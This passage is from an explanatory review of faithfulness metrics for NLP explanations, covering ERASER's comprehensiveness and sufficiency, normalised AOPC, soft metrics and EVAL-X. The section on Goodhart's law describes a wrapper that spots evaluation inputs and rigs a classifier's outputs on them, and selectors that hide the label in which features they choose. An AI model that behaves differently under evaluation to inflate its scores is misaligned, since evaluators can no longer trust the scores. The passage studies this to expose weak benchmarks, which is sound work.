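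Both metrics are working as intended here. A rationale scores well on sufficiency if it contains enough evidence, even if there is more elsewhere, and well on comprehensiveness if it leaves little evidence behind. A reader who sees "awful" highlighted can't tell whether the word is supposed to be enough of the evidence or nearly all of it.

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that the two metrics can reverse each other's rankings also covers a third criterion, infidelity. Infidelity treats attribution scores as predictions of how much the output will change when someone alters the input, and it averages the squared errors, so lower is better. The proof uses one imaginary model with four features that can be on or off, and three explanations of the same output. These are the scores, rescaled so that the model's output is a probability:

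| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

The bold figures are the best in each column, and a different explanation scores best on each criterion. The criteria disagree because features 3 and 4 have a much larger effect together than separately. Switching off either one lowers the probability by at most 0.10, but switching off both lowers it by 0.95. Infidelity switches off one feature at a time in this example, so it gives them little importance, while comprehensiveness removes them together.

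The proof shows that reversals can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, found frequent disagreement in practice, though with a very different test. They made small changes to a text, such as swapping in a synonym or adding a typo, until the predicted label changed. They argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed too, so a faithful explanation should change with it. Their score is 0 when the explanations from before and after the change rank the words identically, and 1 when the rankings are exactly reversed.

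For BERT on film review sentences, plain gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.36, above the 0.22 for gradients multiplied by the input. On the new test with synonyms, plain gradients came last of six methods with 0.17, while gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.66. Manna and Sett ranked the six methods by their combined results on the deletion metrics and again by their combined results on the new test, and every method's rank changed.

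But the new test doesn't reliably show which ranking is right. Two random explanations would have unrelated word rankings and score about 0.5, far above plain gradients and close to the 0.53 for integrated gradients. A model can also change its answer because of one word while treating the other words much as before, and then a faithful explanation should change only a little. Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, but this last case suggests that it isn't necessary either.

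### Choosing a test for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody should expect one metric to win, because "faithful" leaves part of the question open. They break a faithfulness test down into three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run through the model.
- **Assessment:** which response counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one score.

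ERASER's two metrics use different comparisons, and a large fall in probability is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency. AOPC averages the results over several cut-offs. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing criteria in these terms, but their scheme does not cover tests that change the model itself, such as ROAR.

They apply the scheme to the notices in which American lenders must give their reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons with a method called baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. The method switches factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averages each factor's effect.

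The choice of reference applicant matters. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant who only just qualifies, because a notice should tell people where they fell short of approval. One example in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

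It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

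ERASER's metrics disagree about this applicant too. Here, deleting a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value:

| Reasons listed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments, credit use | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The notice that mentions credit use scores better on comprehensiveness, while the one that Shapley produces scores better on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness seems more relevant to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that checking the effect of correcting each factor can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

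Their advice to match the test to the explanation's purpose is sensible, but it also lets a lender pick whichever test its explanations happen to pass. The lender should have to choose and justify the test before seeing the scores.

### High scores and unconvinced lawyers

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compares faithfulness scores with expert opinion in human rights law. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77.

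They focused on two methods for extracting rationales. MaRC searches for passages that are sufficient, comprehensive and short. ISR tries several attribution methods and rationale lengths on each case, and keeps the combination whose removal changes the prediction most. The team normalised both ERASER metrics against a completely masked text and reversed sufficiency, so higher is better throughout this table:

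| | Random | LIME | Attention | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 from the rationale alone | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

MaRC clearly leads on both metrics, but it searches for rationales with the properties they measure, so this is not independent evidence that it explains the classifier better. ISR chooses rationales by the effect of removing them, which probably explains why it does well on comprehensiveness but hardly beats random selection on sufficiency. Attention is also close to random on sufficiency, yet its rationales preserve most of the classifier's accuracy, so the classifier can apparently still reach the right answer from them, but with much less confidence. ROAR produced yet another ranking, with attention first and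 ISR ahead of MaRC.

For the expert comparison, one lawyer marked the important passages in ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation. A second lawyer then read only the extracted passages from each case and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one. The second lawyer found that ISR's rationales met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates and paragraph numbers. The first lawyer's selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens compared with 5,183) but consisted of whole passages that a reader could follow.

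Ten cases judged by one lawyer make a small sample. The team says the expert work cost thousands of euros, and the language models it tried as cheaper judges did not reliably agree with the lawyer. Still, the result is lopsided enough to be good evidence that these rationales would not satisfy a lawyer.

The lawyer's judgment does not show that the rationales are unfaithful. To the lawyer, a "sufficient" rationale was one from which a person could infer a violation, whereas the metric measures whether the classifier stays confident when given only the rationale. If a classifier relied on stray dates and paragraph numbers, a faithful explanation would be full of them, and the lawyer would be right to reject the classifier's reasons. But the fragments may affect the classifier only when most of the surrounding text is masked, in which case the high scores are misleading. Changing the dates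 and paragraph numbers in unmasked cases would help to tell these possibilities apart, because the classifier would still be processing a normal document.

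## Can scores be compared across models, texts and rationale lengths?

Suppose two classifiers each give a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. For an empty text, the first gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.80, perhaps because it was trained mostly on negative reviews. Deleting the entire review lowers the first classifier's probability by 0.40 and the second's by 0.10. A comprehensiveness of 0.09 would be poor for the first classifier but almost as high as possible for the second.

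Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) encountered this problem in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* when they applied ERASER's metrics to human highlights. They used four of ERASER's datasets along with SST, which contains sentences from film reviews, and WikiAttack, which contains Wikipedia comments that annotators had checked for personal attacks. Their four classifiers ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to RoBERTa.

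The human highlights often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across datasets for RoBERTa and was far lower for the simplest classifiers. But on five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). Every classifier received the same highlights, so these differences came from the classifiers.

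Individual rationales scored low for several reasons. In one abusive comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another, so deleting the marked words changed almost nothing. In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other. A person can see the contradiction from those words, but RoBERTa had apparently not learned it, and the rationale got almost the worst possible sufficiency score.

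A harmless comment ending "have a good one" had nearly perfect sufficiency, though it contained no attack to highlight, because the classifier also labels an empty text as harmless.

### Adjusting for an empty text

Carton and colleagues call the fall in confidence from the full text to an empty text the null difference. They divide by it to put different classifiers on the same scale. They also reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and count any rise in confidence as zero. In simplified form, with p as the probability of the originally predicted class:

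null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale)) / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone)) / null difference

They limit both results to between 0 and 1. Here are invented results for the two classifiers above:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
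| Probability for the full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability for an empty text | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Probability with only the rationale | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ERASER comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| ERASER sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.70 |

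The first classifier's raw comprehensiveness is almost four times the second's, but the second's is slightly higher after normalisation. Normalising also reverses the order for sufficiency. Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, normalised sufficiency is the same quantity as retention in ICE.

On the real data, normalising greatly lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless WikiAttack comments. These rationales were barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, deleting the evidence had affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions, but normalising removed most of this gap. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained after normalising, so the classifier's default answer could not explain it.

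An empty text is an awkward reference point, however, because it is a very unfamiliar input for a classifier. When the null difference is close to zero, small changes in probability also produce large changes in the score. The limits on the scores hide some differences between rationales. Deleting the praise from a mixed review can leave a text that looks more negative to the classifier than an empty one, and every rationale that does this gets a comprehensiveness score of 1.

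Scores can differ between two versions of the same classifier. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its normalised scores kept rising and falling with further training. Carton and colleagues warn that these fluctuations could determine the result of a close comparison.

### Padding and repetition

A rationale that contains the entire text gets the best possible normalised score on both metrics. To detect such padding, Carton and colleagues plot fidelity curves. They move a random 5% of the rationale's tokens back into the rest of the text, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recalculate both metrics each time.

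| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency as tokens leave | Comprehensiveness as tokens leave |
|---|---|---|
| Only necessary words | Falls quickly | Falls quickly |
| Several words that each give the answer | Falls slowly | Falls quickly |
| Many irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that work only in combination | Falls quickly | Falls slowly |

For example, if a rationale contains both "awful" and "dreadful", leaving one out hardly changes sufficiency, because the other is enough evidence for the prediction. But the omitted word is now in the text outside the rationale, where it can support the prediction by itself, so comprehensiveness drops.

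The human highlights for film reviews, SST and WikiAttack showed this repetitive pattern. On e-SNLI, the highlighted words seemed to work in combination, which makes sense for a task that compares two sentences. For FEVER, both curves fell quickly. The paper interprets this as a sign of irrelevant words, but by its own scheme it should mean that the rationales were concise.

Accuracy can also change in opposite directions on datasets with similar sufficiency scores. MultiRC and SST both scored about 0.85 on the reversed scale, but when RoBERTa received only the human rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

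### Perfect explanations with different scores

Two models can differ even when their outputs for the full and empty inputs are identical. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models, each with four features that can be on or off. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second. Both models output 1 when all the features are on and 0 when all are off.

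In a linear model, each weight is exactly what its feature contributes, so the weights are a correct attribution. The table shows the total fall in output as the features are switched off, from most to least important for comprehensiveness and from least to most important for this version of sufficiency.

| Features switched off | First model, most important first | Second model, most important first | First model, least important first | Second model, least important first |
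|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores better on both metrics because most of its output depends on one feature. Dividing by the null difference would not change the scores, since that difference is 1 for both models.

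The raw scores are useful to someone who wants a model whose decisions have short explanations, since a one-feature rationale accounts for 70% of the second model's output but only 40% of the first's. But Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure this property of the model separately, using the entropy (spread) of the attribution scores.

The way features combine matters too. In another pair of models, features 1 and 2 together contribute 0.7 and features 3 and 4 together contribute 0.3. The OR model gets each contribution if at least one feature in the pair is on, while the AND model needs both. Trying every possible order of removal gives these limits:

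| Model | Lowest possible average fall | Highest possible average fall |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The lowest figure is both the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. The ranges of the OR and AND models do not overlap, so even the worst explanation of the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best explanation of the OR model.

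### Normalised AOPC

To correct for these limits, Edin and colleagues place each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Normalisation turns the first linear model's comprehensiveness of 0.75 into 1. An explanation that wrongly ranked the second model's features in the order 4, 3, 1, 2 would also have a comprehensiveness of 0.75, but its normalised score would be (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.73.

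The exact version of the method finds the limits by trying every possible ranking of the tokens. A text of 12 tokens has about 479 million rankings, so the team used this version only on texts of up to 12 tokens. (There are only 4,096 different ways to mask those tokens, so a more efficient exact search should be possible, but that number also doubles with each extra token.)

The faster version uses beam search. It tries every token in first place and keeps a fixed number (the beam size) of the most promising choices. It then tries each remaining token in second place, and continues until the rankings are complete. One search looks for the largest total fall and another for the smallest. On the short texts, beam search ranked models and attribution methods in almost the same order as the exact version.

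Beam search still takes a lot of computation. For a text of 100 tokens, ordinary AOPC takes 100 runs of the model, while beam search with a beam size of 5 takes roughly 50,000. With BERT on a powerful graphics processor, that took about a minute, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. A beam size of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. The results can be reused, however, because the limits are the same for every attribution method.

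The team tested eight attribution methods on 12 language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent for the first model but mediocre for the second.

For longer texts, the next table shows the correlation between the rankings before and after normalising. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

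| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Attribution methods: comprehensiveness | Attribution methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changed the rankings of models more than the rankings of attribution methods. The paper describes this pattern as consistent across the datasets, but the order of the models did not change at all for SNLI sufficiency. These correlations are rough because the team trained or tested few models per task (three each for SNLI and AG News).

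For a single model and text, normalising cannot change which attribution method scores best, because every method's score goes through the same subtraction and division. The limits vary from text to text, though, so normalising can change how the methods' averages rank over a dataset. Edin and colleagues consider normalising unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, which seems reasonable unless the methods' scores are very close.

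Some differences between models remained after normalising. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Attribution methods may explain this RoBERTa model less well, perhaps because many of them treat words as independent. But the limits come from a search for the masked texts with the most extreme outputs, so a model that behaves erratically on masked text could have a very wide range, which would make ordinary explanations look worse.

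### Which published comparisons are in doubt?

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw AOPC scores between models. Some tested models that learn to explain themselves or are supposedly interpretable by design. Others tested training methods meant to make models easier to explain, or examined explanations under unusual conditions, such as unfamiliar data.

On the three sentiment datasets, models' comprehensiveness rankings changed little after normalising, so many of these conclusions about comprehensiveness may still hold. The conclusions about sufficiency look less secure.

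The study by Hase and colleagues is one of the eleven. LIME's lower comprehensiveness on classifiers trained with fragments could partly reflect different limits, but its lead over integrated gradients on the same classifiers is a much more reliable result.

Another is Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, which compares one model's scores on different kinds of text. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar texts, but the scores often improved, even after normalising with an empty input. For a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, they report these comprehensiveness scores for DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input:

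| Test texts | DeepLift | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's apparent improvement is no larger than the one from ranking words at random. The model's predictions were probably just easier to disturb on unfamiliar texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend reporting a random baseline with them.

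Comparing scores with a random baseline is easy and worth doing because it can show that an explanation is better than chance. It does not make models fully comparable, though, because the margin over chance still depends on the model. For both of the linear models above, random rankings have an average comprehensiveness of 0.625, but the perfect explanations score 0.125 higher for the first model and 0.275 higher for the second.

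Researchers still compare raw scores. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models to make them more efficient. They found that explanations often became less faithful, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. The paper uses the raw formulas, although Maistro and Ruotsalo, who co-wrote it, also worked on normalised AOPC. Removing layers often made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy as well. If a smaller model is less confident from the start, its confidence has less room to fall when the rationale is removed, and its comprehensiveness can be lower for that reason alone.

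*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on text rewritten to protect privacy makes a model's explanations less faithful. Answering this requires comparing models, so raw deletion scores would have the same weakness.

### How long should a rationale be?

Comparing attribution methods on one model avoids these problems, but evaluators still have to choose how many words to keep. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras found that scores on both normalised metrics tended to rise as rationales got longer. At longer lengths, however, the scores generally separated real explanations from random ones less well, because a large random selection also contains plenty of evidence. On MultiRC, rationales containing 30% of the words scored better than those containing 20%, but the scores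 were less informative.

Using a single rationale length for a whole dataset also ignores differences between texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the length separately for each text. They mask the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum, usually 20% of the text, and keep the length at which masking changes the model's output most. The resulting rationales were shorter and mostly more comprehensive, though sometimes less sufficient. The better comprehensiveness is unsurprising because the procedure selects for almost the same change in output that comprehensiveness measures.

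Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, set the length without running the model again. They treat the attribution scores as a line running along the text and keep its peaks. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. Here is an invented example:

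| Token | The | acting | is | truly | awful | and | dull | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The average score is about 0.20, so the peaks are "awful" and "dull". "Acting" scores higher than its neighbours but is below average, and "truly" scores lower than "awful" beside it. Keeping the top two tokens would instead give "truly awful" and miss the second complaint, "dull".

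They tested this on e-SNLI with six versions of common attribution methods. On average, the method selected 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for words, and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people had marked about four. Choosing the length this way made integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input agree more with the other methods, but the gains over always keeping four tokens were tiny. Above five tokens, there was no gain. The method is therefore most useful when there are no human highlights to help choose a sensible fixed length.

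Kamp and colleagues measured how well methods agree with each other and with people, not how faithful they are. Agreement depends on rationale length, because two methods that each select nearly the whole text will select mostly the same text. The follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), makes this point and refines the peak-finding method.

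Using such lengths for comprehensiveness would give integrated gradients an advantage unrelated to the quality of its ranking, because it would delete about seven tokens and SHAP fewer than five. The length can differ between texts in a fair test, but it should be the same for every method compared on a given text.

### Removing part of every word

Zhao and Aletras avoid choosing a rationale length by partly erasing every token. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their soft comprehensiveness metric sets each of these numbers to zero with a probability equal to the token's attribution score. If "awful" scores 0.9 and "plot" scores 0.1, about 90% of the numbers for "awful" and 10% of those for "plot" become zero. Soft sufficiency instead keeps about 90% of the numbers for "awful" and 10% of those for "plot". The rest of the calculation follows the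 normalised formulas from Carton and colleagues.

Unlike ERASER's metrics, the soft versions use the size of every score, not just the ranking. Zhao and Aletras also expect the altered inputs to be less unfamiliar to the model, because no word has to be removed completely. They did not test this directly, and an embedding with most of its numbers missing is not a normal input either.

They compared the diagnosticity of the soft metrics with that of the ordinary "hard" ones, again by pairing real explanations with random ones. They used five attribution methods on four datasets:

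| Dataset | Hard comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Hard sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions were better on average and in six of the eight comparisons in the table. The exceptions were soft sufficiency on AG News and soft comprehensiveness on MultiRC. (The paper's text has these two the wrong way round.)

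For an SST review containing the phrase "looking for something hard with which to bludgeon myself unconscious", hard sufficiency scored a random explanation slightly better than one from gradients multiplied by the input (0.787 against 0.743). Soft sufficiency scored the gradient explanation much better than the random one (0.975 against 0.557).

These averages are hard to reconcile with the 76.7% for hard comprehensiveness and 73.6% for hard sufficiency that Chan and colleagues found on BERT. Different datasets don't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams tested BERT on SST and AG News, and hard comprehensiveness scored about 75% on each in the earlier study but about 41% in the later one.

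The choice of attribution methods probably explains part of the gap. Chan and colleagues included LIME and word omission, which have a built-in advantage on deletion metrics. Zhao and Aletras used neither, testing instead integrated gradients, DeepLift, gradients multiplied by the input, and two methods based on attention. If some of those methods really are no better than random on these models, even a perfect metric would have low diagnosticity.

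Ties may explain more of it. Zhao and Aletras, like Chan and colleagues, count a tie as a failure. A random metric that never tied would score 50%, so an average of 39.4% means either that hard comprehensiveness often gave random explanations the higher score or that many pairs tied. Zhao and Aletras also count every rise in confidence as zero, which Chan and colleagues did not, so two explanations tie at zero if neither lowers the model's confidence at any cut-off. If a quarter of the pairs had tied, for example, hard comprehensiveness would have been right in 39.4 / 75 = 52.5% of the rest. Dividing by the null difference is a less likely cause, because the two explanations in a pair are for the same text and model and so have the same divisor.

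The paper does not report how many pairs tied, so some of the soft metrics' advantage could come from having fewer ties. Even if none of it does, 52.9% and 46.2% are poor results for such an easy test. The two studies show that a metric's diagnosticity depends heavily on the attribution methods and scoring rules, so neither figure is a fixed property of comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

Researchers still use the soft metrics, and *Disagreeing Rationales* reports them alongside the hard ones. But their results aren't directly comparable between methods whose scores have different averages. A method with higher scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and deletes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which tends to help it on both. An explanation that gives every word a score of 1 gets a perfect result on both soft metrics, although it doesn't distinguish between words. *Faithfulness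 Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects for this by rescaling each method's scores to the same average. The random explanations in a diagnosticity test may also have a different average score from the real ones, so some of the soft metrics' correct choices could reflect how much text they removed rather than which words.

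## Can the scores be raised without explaining the model better?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on both a classifier and the words highlighted in its input. Someone can therefore improve the scores by changing only the classifier, or by searching for highlights that score better with the same classifier. Researchers have done both and drawn almost opposite conclusions about the metrics.

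### Changing the model

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) raised both scores by adding a wrapper to an ordinary classifier, while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) The wrapper works because ERASER runs the classifier on three kinds of input that are easy to tell apart: the full text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale.

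The wrapper contains a detector, a second BERT model trained to identify these inputs. For the two shortened kinds, the detector also predicts which class the original classifier chose for the full text, so with two classes it has five possible outputs. When the detector identifies a full text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output. The wrapper sets the probability of "positive" to 1 when the detector identifies the rationale for a positive prediction, and to 0 when it identifies the text left after deleting such a rationale.

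The paper's example is "I like this movie. The acting is great.", with "like", "acting is great" as the rationale:

| | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for the full text | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability with only the rationale | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency, sign reversed | 0.1 | 0.3 |

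Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both metrics. The wrapper's two scores add up to 1, which is the most any classifier can achieve. Writing p for the probability of the originally predicted class shows why:

comprehensiveness + reversed sufficiency
= [p(full text) − p(text without rationale)] + [p(rationale alone) − p(full text)]
= p(rationale alone) − p(text without rationale)

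The probability for the full text cancels out, leaving the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The sum therefore depends only on the classifier's outputs for two texts it would never normally receive, and the wrapper can change those outputs freely.

The team tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. These are the results for BoolQ:

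| Highlights | Comprehensiveness: before | Comprehensiveness: after | Reversed sufficiency: before | Reversed sufficiency: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words scored far better than LIME did without it. The same happened with comprehensiveness on MultiRC, where random words rose from 0.10 to 0.75 and LIME without the wrapper scored 0.31. (The paper's scores for random words on film reviews are identical to those for BoolQ and conflict with its own chart, so they are probably a copying error.)

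Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve. On film reviews, the original classifier's average confidence with only the rationale was 85.8%, already fairly close to the maximum. Its average confidence without the rationale was still 77.7%, so the wrapper could lower it a lot.

The detector recognised 99% of full texts, and the classifier's F1 score never fell by more than 1.5 points. Hsia and colleagues say that the highlights also stayed the same in most cases. This is most plausible for attention, which needs only one run on the full text. LIME runs the classifier on many texts with missing words, and the detector could misclassify those as rationales. LIME's highlights are only sure to stay the same if LIME is applied to the classifier inside the wrapper.

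Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not suitable as benchmarks. They argue that people are supposed to try to score well on a benchmark, and that doing so should produce something useful. For example, lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision.

Their results also suggest a partial defence, which is to report the wrapped scores for random words as well. On BoolQ, LIME's lead over random words in comprehensiveness was 0.08 both before and after wrapping, and attention fell below random words. The random scores would therefore show readers that most of the improvement had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. The comparison is approximate because the team trained a separate detector for each kind of highlight. Someone determined to cheat could also train the detector to ignore randomly shortened texts, which would make the random baseline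 look normal.

### Highlights that encode the answer

Select-then-predict models can also use the label codes that Yu and colleagues identified, in which the choice of input gives away the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained a method called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. This code needs only ten positions, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

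The same kind of training can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose a model predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. If a blood test shows heart injury, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the two images and leave the test out of the explanation. The predictor can then infer the test result from which image it receives.

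Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to detect such codes. It uses a separate evaluator model, trained on inputs with a random half of their features hidden so that it cannot learn the selector's code. The evaluator then predicts the label from the rationale alone. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. When they trained a selector with this kind of predictor, the evaluator's accuracy on the pixels that selector chose was 86.7%.

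EVAL-X resembles sufficiency but does not come from ERASER. It uses the correct labels and a different model. Hase and colleagues point out that its results may therefore not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model people use.

Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X on film reviews by highlighting the words in each review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. These highlights use nothing from the classifier except its answer. With one highlighted word, the accuracy of EVAL-X's evaluator was only 61.5%, against 92.5% for the classifier, so EVAL-X would have detected the code. With ten words it was 83.7%, which is within the 10% drop that the team allowed, and with 100 words it was 92.4%.

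Someone who has the evaluator can do even better with a single word, by running the evaluator on each word of a review until one produces the desired label.

Unlike the single pixels, which are empty codes, the highlights from the word list contain real evidence for the label. For a negative review, they would probably include words such as "awful". EVAL-X correctly shows that the highlights support the label, but it cannot show whether the classifier used them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) later formally defined encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Their definition covers explanations that predict the label better than the values of the selected features alone should allow, so it fits the pixels much better than the word list.

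### Searching for the best highlights

Zhou and Shah change the highlights without changing the classifier. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, people should search directly for the explanation with the best scores instead of generating one with LIME or gradients and then scoring it.

They use beam search, as Edin and colleagues later did for normalised AOPC, with a beam size of 100. The search looks for the ranking with the highest value of comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. These are the results for a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from film reviews:

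| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Beam search scores best on both metrics, but LIME achieves about 89% of beam search's improvement over random words on comprehensiveness and 93% on sufficiency. Beam search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. A beam size of 1 cut the time to 0.38 seconds and still gave a comprehensiveness of 0.717. These sentences were short, and longer texts would take far more time.

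Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had merely exploited the two metrics. On the other four metrics that Chan and colleagues compared, the results were mixed:

- Beam search had the best fraction to flip (25.2%, compared with 28.1% for LIME).
- Its top-token flip rate was 25.0%, close to the best result of 26.4% for word omission.
- Its correlation was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527.
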